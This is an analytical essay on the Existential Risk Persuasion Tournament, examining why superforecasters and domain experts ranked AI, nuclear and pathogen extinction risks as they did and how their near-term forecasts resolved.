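Pessimism may also be the wrong explanation for the correlation. When Rodriguez asked Karger whether some people were just gloomy and others cheerful, he replied that the data can't distinguish this from a reasoned belief that the risks are connected. Someone who expects AI to make pathogens easier to engineer, or nuclear crises harder to control, has good reason to give higher figures for all three hazards because of that one belief about AI.

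To find out more, Karger suggested asking people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If those most afraid of AI also think humanity was very lucky to avoid one, their fear of AI probably comes partly from a broader view of how easily things go wrong.

### Why months of argument changed so few minds

The organisers encouraged participants to persuade one another by giving cash prizes to those whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. But the institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

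The main exception is the AI experts' median, which fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median went from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the difference shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio shrank much less, from 12 to about eight. The superforecasters had moved slightly further from the experts' original position, so the experts' arguments can't have impressed them much. The experts may have been persuaded, or they may have been reacting to news that people were paying more attention to AI safety, as Karger suggests. The shift is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they weren't, because the participants had spent months reading each other's reasons.

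The prizes may have rewarded the wrong people. They went to participants who wrote good explanations, not to the readers who were convinced by them. On short-run questions, a reader who learned from a good argument might later win a prize for accuracy, but no such prize was possible for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a psychological explanation that contrasts two models of a forecaster. The first is a Bayesian, who revises each belief in proportion to the strength of new evidence. A Bayesian treats the considered opinion of a well-informed person as evidence, so a superforecaster whose estimate is 0.4% should normally raise it a little after meeting a careful expert whose estimate is 3%, and the expert should lower theirs. If the participants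 were Bayesians, it would be puzzling that their forecasts hardly moved in four months.

In the second picture, people have limited time and attention and look for evidence that supports what they already think. Fear of being shown wrong normally keeps this habit in check, but people are freer to believe what they like when the forecast date is further away. Someone who makes a bold prediction about next year may soon look foolish, but nobody will be embarrassed in 2022 by a forecast for 2100.

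Two findings fit the second picture. Participants who were strongly convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, as people might if they had mostly noticed evidence for their own side.

Karger gave another explanation for the first finding in the interview. Progress that is about to accelerate sharply looks much like slow, steady progress at first, so a person who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Karger found little difference between the short-run forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the third least worried, as one would expect if they disagreed only about what happens later. Biased and unbiased believers in AI risk would therefore get similar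 results on this test.

Overestimating other people's fears is better evidence of bias, but people of all opinions tend to assume that others think as they do. And because 2100 is so far off, a sceptical superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 is as safe from embarrassment as someone who puts it much higher.

It isn't always irrational to keep the same forecast after hearing other people's arguments. Someone who already knew what AI researchers feared, and had factored that into their forecast, would learn little from hearing it again. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, noted that most of the experts had arrived with considered views. Some arguments also added little. Karger recalled that an expert would cite the estimates in Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the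 discussion would get no further. On other questions, forecasters did update when a teammate pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

Participants tend to blame the format. One waited more than a week for most replies and had usually forgotten the subject by the time they came. This participant found that other people's notes seemed hastily written and were hard to follow, and gradually lost the motivation to continue. They thought it would have helped to use teams of three to five and to ask experts to concentrate on questions they knew something about. Another participant wondered whether separating experts from superforecasters at the start had encouraged tribal loyalty, making each side resist changing its views when the organisers merged the teams. One who finished the tournament said it had felt like a drag at times, and that a sense of commitment and the money were among the reasons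 for staying.

The organisers asked each participant to work on at least 15 questions, which made discussion less productive. One superforecaster thought the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, though it continued for nearly three months, and would have spent the time on a few central disagreements about AI. The rule against sharing dangerous information also hindered discussion of pathogens. A biology expert named it as one reason for failing to convince the superforecasters that synthetic biology had made disasters more likely.

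Some contributions were poor. One participant remembered teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Karger, who read the discussions live, found some of them excellent, but others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". A few absurd answers hardly affect a median, but they give serious participants a reason to stop listening to their teammates.

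Karger accepts much of this. He would now ask fewer questions, structure the debates and perhaps put people on video calls. But he points out that critics can always say participants should have spent longer, and he believes the tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks.

The AI sceptics and worried researchers in the institute's 2023 study had a single topic and moderated calls, and they hardly changed their estimates either. This is good evidence that better conversation wouldn't have closed the gap between the most committed people on each side. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the organisers picked those 22 people because they disagreed strongly. An AI expert who put the risk at 3% and a superforecaster who put it at 0.4%, neither very sure, might have moved much closer after a few long conversations, but they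 had little chance to have any during the tournament.

### Forecasters who understood the other side

For reciprocal scoring, participants predicted the forecasts of both the superforecasters and the domain experts. The institute found that the most accurate participants on this task gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Some readers take this as a reason to trust the lower figures, because someone who can predict what others think has presumably listened to them, and listening carefully is part of good judgement.

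The superforecasters' edge in this task came from predicting one another's answers. They have their own online forum and a common approach to forecasting, so they may just know how other superforecasters think. Since they also gave lower risk estimates than the experts, their edge would by itself link high scores to low risk estimates. This can't fully explain the link, because the top-scoring experts also gave lower estimates than other experts did.

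The scoring method may also contribute, because a worried forecaster can greatly overestimate a median that is close to zero, but nobody can underestimate it by much. Suppose two people assume that everyone agrees with them, so each predicts their own estimate of AI extinction risk as the median for both groups. One predicts 0.4% and the other 10%, while the true medians are 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. The first person is almost exactly right about the superforecasters and 2.6 points too low for the experts. The second is 9.6 and seven points too high, respectively. If the score depends on the squared error in percentage points, as in the basic version of the method, the first person scores much better for both groups, even though neither has considered other people's views.

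Some good forecasters give higher estimates of AI risk. A commenter under the institute's announcement listed forecasters who had stood out in recent public contests, including the group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, and noted that most of them gave AI a higher chance of causing disaster than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the list was short and that a blogger interested in AI risk had compiled it.

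## Whether the order survives other ways of asking and counting

The published ranking compares the median forecasts of whole groups. The people who best predicted others' forecasts may also be better judges of risk, so their own medians are worth checking separately. Hadshar reports these medians for AI, using the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score.

| Forecast for AI | Top-scoring superforecasters (16) | All superforecasters (88) | Top-scoring AI experts (5) | All AI experts (29 or 30) |
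|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.46% | 0.73% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 3% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.088% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 3% |

High scorers in both groups were less worried about AI than their groups as a whole, and the gap between experts and superforecasters was smaller among them. The top-scoring experts' estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100 was under three times the top-scoring superforecasters', compared with eight times for the full groups. This doesn't prove that the lower estimates are better, because giving low estimates may itself help people score well.

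AI probably still ranked first among high scorers for extinction by 2100, perhaps by a small margin, but this has to be inferred because Hadshar's comparison covers only AI. The full group of superforecasters put nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074%. High scorers gave lower estimates for every source of risk, so their nuclear estimate was probably below that, and therefore below their 0.088% for AI. AI would lose first place only if they thought nuclear extinction more likely than superforecasters in general did.

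The order for 2050 is more doubtful. The top scorers put the risk of extinction from AI by then at 0.002%, a fifth of the 0.01% that the full group gave for nuclear weapons. Unless the top scorers' nuclear forecast was also at least five times lower than the full group's, they ranked nuclear weapons first.

The five top-scoring AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, less than half the 0.55% that the nuclear experts gave for nuclear weapons. But this compares only the top scorers in one group with all 13 members of the other. The top-scoring fifth of the nuclear experts would be two or three people, too few for a useful median.

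### Other averages

The institute has published the participants' forecasts and its analysis code in *xpt-lib*. Pooling the superforecasters with experts of every kind gives about 160 forecasts for each hazard. Nearly all of these come from the same people, whereas the domain experts' ranking uses a different group for each hazard.

The table below converts each person's forecast of extinction by 2100 into a constant yearly risk, then averages the answers above zero in three ways. A 1% risk by 2100 is about 129 in a million each year. The geometric mean multiplies the *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, which gives very high answers less influence than the ordinary mean. For example, the geometric mean of 0.01% and 1% is 0.1%.

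| Hazard | Answers above zero | Median, per million a year | Mean, per million a year | Geometric mean, per million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 156 | 129 | 1,200 | 55 |
| Nuclear weapons | 151 | 13 | 208 | 9.4 |
| Non-anthropogenic risks | 150 | 0.64 | 84 | 0.47 |

AI ranks first and nuclear weapons second by all three methods. The AI estimate is ten times the nuclear estimate by the median and about six times by either mean. Pathogens are not included in this comparison because the main tournament had no question about extinction from them.

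The ordinary mean puts natural hazards much closer to nuclear weapons, largely because of one person's answer. That answer, the highest for natural hazards, was 50% by 2100 and accounts for about 70% of the mean.

The individual forecasts behind these averages vary widely. Even without the zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end, forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 run from about one in a million to 37%, and those for nuclear weapons run from about one in 140,000 to 4%. The AI experts disagreed too. Apart from two much lower answers, their forecasts were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, so most were not close to the group's 3% median.

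The order reverses at the bottom of the range, where the 5th percentile for nuclear weapons is about seven times that for AI. Forecasters who dismissed the danger from AI seem to have dismissed it more completely than others dismissed nuclear war, perhaps because nuclear weapons undoubtedly exist.

The forecaster at a given percentile for AI risk may not be the one at that percentile for nuclear risk, so the percentiles can't show how many participants personally ranked AI above nuclear weapons. A majority could in principle rank the two hazards in the opposite order from the group medians. Someone could use the published data to count how many participants ranked AI higher.

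Five of 157 participants gave a probability of exactly zero for extinction from any cause, as did seven of 163 for AI, ten of 161 for nuclear weapons and nine of 159 for natural hazards. Superforecasters gave all five of the zeros for any cause and most of the others. This is odd for skilled forecasters, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who really assigns zero to an event. They probably meant that the risk was too small to bother estimating.

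The averages above leave out forecasts of zero, since a single one would make the geometric mean zero. Including them would lower the medians slightly. There are more forecasts of zero for nuclear weapons than for AI, so AI's lead would probably grow a little.

### How much precision the medians have

In 2024, two evaluators reviewed the tournament's report for The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison that The Unjournal asked an AI model to write, lists their statistical criticisms but not their reasoning. According to this list, the evaluators thought the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly and the methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate. They also objected that the report hadn't estimated dependence or carried out statistical inference.

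The confidence intervals are easy to misread because they show only the uncertainty in the median. The institute calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the participants' answers and finding the median each time. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only about twice the bottom, even though individuals' answers differed by factors of many thousands.

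A commenter under the institute's announcement explained that the interval describes what the median person of this kind would forecast and leaves out each person's own uncertainty. Its width depends mainly on how tightly answers cluster near the middle, and people tend to choose round numbers. If many superforecasters answer 1%, most of the new samples will also have a median near 1%, however widely the other answers vary. The interval therefore doesn't show how far the forecast might be from the real risk.

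Dependence could make even this limited interval too narrow. Teammates had read each other's reasons, so 88 forecasts contain less information than the forecasts of 88 strangers. For an ordinary mean, the variance grows by a factor of

*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

where *m* is the size of each team and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' forecasts. With teams of 12 and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.2, and the interval should be about 1.8 times as wide. The effect on a median would be roughly similar. AI's lead over nuclear weapons in the pooled forecasts looks large enough to survive that. The experts' placing of pathogens above nuclear weapons, which rests on seven people, does not.

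The way forecasts are combined, which the evaluators criticized, affects the estimated size of the risks more than their ranking. The mean yearly risk from AI is 22 times the geometric mean, but AI ranks first by both measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* offers some support for using medians. It reports that, on questions that have since resolved, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, though this benefit may not extend to forecasts of extinction by 2100.

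The evaluators also asked whether showing participants earlier forecasts had anchored them, so that they stayed too close to those numbers. Anchoring could affect the order of the risks as well as their estimated levels. Anyone starting from Ord's estimates would already have AI far ahead of nuclear war, though the superforecasters finished with a much smaller ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk than Ord's. A comparison group shown no earlier estimates would have shown whether some of AI's remaining lead came from anchoring.

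The statistics are largely unchanged in the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, according to *Deep Analysis*. The published version confirms that the relevant analyses include forecasts from people who left early.

### AI's share of the total

The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is 38% of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause, but 81% of 0.47%, the sum of their medians for the separate hazards. Depending on which total they use, someone could therefore report that superforecasters attributed a minority or a large majority of the risk to AI.

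Causes the tournament didn't ask about may account for part of the difference. But medians can produce such a gap even when nothing is missing, as three imaginary forecasters show:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Second | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Third | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |

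AI's median is 40% of the median total, but 67% of the sum of the three medians. The sum is smaller than the median total because each forecaster gives one risk a high estimate, and taking the median for each risk leaves out most of those high estimates. Neither calculation gives the typical forecaster's view, since the forecasters' own shares for AI are 90%, 33% and 12.5%.

Ordinary means don't have this problem, because the mean of the totals equals the sum of the means of their parts. In the pooled forecasts, AI's mean yearly risk is about 73% of the mean for extinction from any cause. Nuclear weapons account for 13% and natural hazards for 5%, which leaves roughly a tenth for pathogens and everything else. This suggests unnamed causes explain only a modest part of the gap between the superforecasters' two totals. The evidence is indirect, though, because the pool also includes the experts,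 and the highest forecasts strongly influence the mean.

AI's share of the total risk, which the superforecasters estimated in a separate question, also depends on the date. For extinction, it was 1% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 38% by 2100. For catastrophe by 2100, it was 24%, compared with 44% for nuclear weapons.

### Percentages and odds

The institute's survey of the public produced the clearest evidence that wording can change the size of these forecasts. Among 912 college graduates, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

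The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, about 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the medians given as percentages. With gaps this large, few people can have had a settled belief that both formats measured.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement attributed the different answers to the format, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. Another suspected the examples, and proposed showing the same rare events as percentages, then showing odds alongside ordinary events, such as a die landing on five. Either explanation would make the public's absolute figures close to worthless.

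The effect on the ranking is less clear. AI's share of the total rose only from 40% to 50%, even though the estimates for AI and for total risk both fell sharply. A format that shrinks every estimate by the same factor doesn't change their order. But members of the public had put AI and nuclear weapons at 2% each, so even a slight difference in how the format affected the two would put one ahead of the other.

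An employee of the institute said they were surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, partly because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' answers give this some support. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and a few people gave far lower answers for 2100, so they were evidently able to write tiny numbers as percentages.

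The commenter who had blamed the format replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, their 0.38% for AI would become about one in 260,000. The experts' ranking could also change if specialists in different fields reacted differently. If AI experts' estimate fell a hundredfold, from 3% to 0.03%, and nuclear experts' estimate stayed at 0.55%, AI would rank below nuclear. There is no particular reason to expect such an uneven reaction, but only a test on experts could rule it out.

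The institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its next steps, and the employee said a project on them was under way. One proposed method is to ask for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and then for a more precise estimate. Another is to show people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from all pathogens and 0.8% for natural ones would be shown that they attribute 80% of the risk to natural pathogens, and could then revise their answers.

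Better methods might strengthen AI's lead. People rarely think about one-in-a-million events, so they may be more likely to overstate tiny probabilities than to understate them, for example by writing 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. This error would inflate the smallest estimates most, so correcting it would lower the figures for natural hazards and nuclear weapons by more than the figure for AI.

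### Disasters with more than one cause

An AI system might kill people with nuclear weapons or an engineered pathogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* quotes the tournament's nuclear question, which was whether "incidents involving nuclear weapons" would cause extinction. The AI question was whether artificial intelligence would cause it. A nuclear war started by an AI system would fit both descriptions.

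Several teams counted nuclear and biological disasters caused by AI as AI risk. Many forecasters on one team mentioned AI developing or releasing a dangerous pathogen, by accident or on purpose. Another team worried that overconfident armed forces would use AI in strategic planning without understanding it. A third imagined a self-improving military computer virus that passes a test of its ability to start a nuclear war, then starts one to demonstrate that ability. Participants answering the nuclear question also named the effect of advanced AI as a source of uncertainty, so some may have counted the same scenarios as nuclear risk.

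This would matter to the order only if a large part of the AI risk involved other weapons. If the superforecasters counted AI-started nuclear wars only under AI, moving them all to the nuclear column would put nuclear weapons above AI only if these wars made up more than about 40% of the AI figure. If the superforecasters counted them in both columns, removing them from AI would reverse the order only if they made up more than 80% of the AI figure.

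The domain experts' order is a little easier to upset. Moving a third of their AI risk to pathogens would make the two risks equal, at about 2% each. An expert who expects AI-designed pandemics could reasonably attribute that share to pathogens. AI would still be responsible for those deaths, so a ranking by cause would differ from a ranking by weapon. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would reduce the danger from both AI and pathogens.

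### Where participants would spend money

The institute also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide resources among the risks. In one question they had an extra $10,000 to spend on avoiding existential risk, and in another they had 100 new researchers who could work in many fields. In a third, they had $50 billion to divide and were told to imagine that nobody was yet spending anything on avoiding catastrophic risks.

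The two groups answered three questions in each of two surveys, giving 12 sets of answers. Hadshar reports that AI received the largest allocation in 11 of them. The exception was after the tournament, when superforecasters dividing the $50 billion put nuclear weapons first and AI second. In both groups and both surveys, AI's share was smaller on the $50 billion question than on the other two.

Hadshar suggests that participants considered AI underfunded. The $10,000 and the researchers would add to existing work, so it makes sense to send them where too little is being done, even if another danger deserves more money overall. The $50 billion question set aside existing spending, and the superforecasters preferred to spend that money on nuclear risk.

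Another possible reason is the wording, since the $10,000 question referred to existential risk and the $50 billion question to catastrophic risk. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. But they had put AI first on the same $50 billion question before the tournament, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Some of them either changed their minds over the four months or didn't answer the later survey.

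These answers are only indirect evidence about how participants ranked the risks. A person might consider AI the greatest danger but give it nothing because they believed money couldn't help, or might give it the most because they thought a few researchers could achieve a lot in a young field. The answers do show that superforecasters could favor giving AI the largest share of new money and researchers while being less worried about it than the experts, with a median estimate of 0.38%.

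## What the forecasts resolved since 2022 show about whom to trust

By mid-2025, some of the tournament's short-run questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare participants' forecasts with outcomes as well as with each other. In September 2025 it published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions about AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The institute puts the tournament's total at 172 questions, not 59, presumably because it now counts each forecast date separately.

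### A near tie

The study found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the field to about the 57th percentile. Superforecasters were almost as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

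The educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile. Their extinction forecasts, which put the risk from AI and from nuclear weapons at 2% each, therefore deserve less weight than those of either main group.

Forecasters found it easier to beat the public than to beat the two simple rules the institute tested, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Participants' median forecasts did better than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

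A good score on these questions is limited evidence that someone can judge extinction risk. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right about human survival every year until humanity goes extinct. Similarly, someone who habitually expects little to happen can score well over three years in which little changed on most questions, without being a good judge of unprecedented dangers.

### AI moved faster than either group expected

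Participants' forecasts were least accurate in the areas that changed fastest. Participants predicted the scores that the best AI models would reach by June 2025 on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). They also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

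| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by much more. On each of the four questions, the experts had assigned the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. If the results were independent, someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

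The four results aren't independent, because AI models improved faster than most people expected, and that probably explains most of each result. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by between two and four to one. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't make the experts good forecasters of AI, because they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

Participants also seem to have expected the inputs to AI progress to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Epoch put yearly growth in spending on AI training at 34% to 91%. The superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11%, and the experts', pooled across all specialities, was 5.7% to 19.5%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year slightly more than doubles spending, while 34% multiplies it by about ten.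 Both groups also expected smaller gains from better algorithms than Epoch did. Epoch's numbers are estimates, so they don't prove the participants wrong, but the gap may help explain why the test results came as a surprise.

Forecasters have kept making this kind of mistake. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although the same methods work well on other subjects. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. Alexander notes that some experts don't accept that there is a general problem.

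Some evidence suggests that forecasters can predict AI progress fairly well over a short period. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but they were 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Those forecasts covered a single year, so they don't excuse the tournament's errors over three years.

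### Too much hope for climate technology

By contrast, both superforecasters and domain experts overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

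The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and these two climate technologies. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate technologies, which probably helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The tournament's AI specialists also underestimated how fast their own subject would move, which counts against the common suspicion that specialists exaggerate the pace of change in their field.

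Although the two groups were about equally accurate overall, the resolved questions give a modest reason to trust the experts more on AI, at least on how quickly the technology will improve. They help much less with nuclear and biological risk, because when a rare event doesn't occur over three years, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% both look right.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

One of the tournament's aims was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future than less accurate forecasters do. If the best short-run forecasters had all been worried about AI, or all unworried, that would have been a reason to give their view more weight.

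The Forecasting Research Institute found little relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. It divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy, compared the groups' median estimates, and calculated the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run forecasts are the most credible.

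This doesn't prove that no link exists. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to count as significant by the usual standard. A score based on 38 questions also contains a lot of luck, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero. If half the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14 and would probably not be significant.

The comparison also appears to use accuracy across all subjects, although only the AI forecasts have much to do with AI risk. A participant who foresaw the progress in AI but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen would get a middling score. On the AI questions alone, the more accurate group was also more worried, but this doesn't show that the better AI forecasters within each group were more worried.

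Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. That measure of good judgement therefore supports the lower figures, but accuracy on the resolved questions supports neither side.

### Whether faster progress means greater danger

The superforecasters' errors on AI seem like a reason for them to raise their estimates of AI risk. Many of the arguments for low estimates in 2022 relied on AI taking a long time to arrive. If it is arriving sooner, it has more of the century in which to do harm, and people have less time to learn how to control it. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years, which is some reason for them to distrust their much smaller probabilities on the same subject.

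If the superforecasters nearly doubled their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, AI would rank first for catastrophe, as it already does for extinction.

Faster AI progress doesn't by itself show greater danger. A high score on a mathematics test is evidence of ability, but it is little evidence of what goals an AI system will have, whether people will give it control or whether they could stop it. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Even if they became certain of AGI by then and changed nothing else, their overall forecast would rise only to that 1%, half the AI experts' overall figure in the same survey.

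The resolved questions also concern a topic on which the two sides were already fairly close. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed significantly more about near-term AI than about AI risk. Results on near-term AI can therefore resolve only a small part of the disagreement about AI risk.

More recent expert opinion gives the reply some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The tournament's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5%. The comparison gives no sign that four years of rapid progress made experts in general more alarmed. It doesn't show that anyone became calmer either, because the respondents are different and the definitions may be too.

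The reply is persuasive against a large automatic increase, such as multiplying the superforecasters' risk figure by the size of their error on the tests, but less persuasive as a reason to leave the figure unchanged. The same people who underestimated AI also made the 1% forecast, and they made it when they still thought AGI by 2070 was unlikely.

### Why extinction forecasts can't be scored

The usual way to judge a probability forecast is to compare it with what happened. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).

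If AI has not driven humanity extinct by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast would receive a squared-error penalty of about 0.00001, and the AI experts' 3% forecast a penalty of 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect. Survival would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to 1, because both groups expected it. Extinction would favor the experts much more strongly, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

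Scorers can compare probability forecasts for ordinary events by collecting many similar cases, but human extinction offers only one. Across 1,000 cases, a 3% forecast implies about 30 occurrences and a 0.38% forecast about four, so the actual count would show which forecast was better.

In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues imagine that humanity is unknowingly on course for a great-power war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. Anyone who foresaw such a war in 2022 would have had no forecasting score to prove it until it was too late.

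### What 2030 could add

The next set of questions resolves in 2030. The most revealing may be whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. The question's weakness is that it depends on one person's opinion.

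Other questions concern AI's effect on the economy, including the share of people in rich countries who are in work or looking for it, American spending on computer research, and the share of American output from software and information services. These could be more informative than another round of test scores, because the sceptics in the institute's 2023 study mainly doubted that capable AI would quickly transform the world, and economic figures are more direct evidence on that point.

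The questions on disease and nuclear weapons will probably reveal less about which group forecasts better. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so they will be about equally accurate whatever happens. Their forecasts for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by then were also close. Results on further climate questions, covering global temperature, hydrogen costs, carbon capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind, will show whether the forecasters' optimism in 2022 was mistaken or whether they only expected progress too soon.

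The widest disagreement in the 2023 study was over whether advanced AI develops dangerous goals, and none of the questions the institute highlights for 2030 tests this. The institute plans to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who don't. That would be a better test than the first three years allowed, though both groups placed most of the extinction risk from AI after 2030.

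## Whether other panels reach the same order

The questions due to resolve by 2030 can't settle which hazard is most likely to cause extinction, but the tournament's order can be compared with the rankings of other people who rated several hazards together. Two earlier sets of estimates put AI at or near the top, as the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts did. But both earlier sets put engineered pathogens above nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters put nuclear war second.

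### A conference survey from 2008

The older set comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks held in Oxford in July 2008. Participants answered an informal survey about eight kinds of disaster, guessing the chance that each would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

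| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
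| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building machines atom by atom, tied with AI for first place in 2008, but the 2022 tournament had no question about them. The categories also overlap. All wars together rank above engineered pandemics, but nuclear war alone ranks below them.

A billion people were about 15% of humanity in 2008, so the middle column is close to the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. Participants in the 2008 survey thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill that many people, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters' figures for 2100 have almost the same ratios. The survey's median for AI is 5% for both outcomes, as if any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

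Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. They also mention unpacking bias, people's tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when a survey lists its parts separately.

### Ord's estimates from 2020

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes a collapse of civilisation that humanity never recovers from. He put the total risk at one in six and cautioned that the individual figures were meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

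| Source | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
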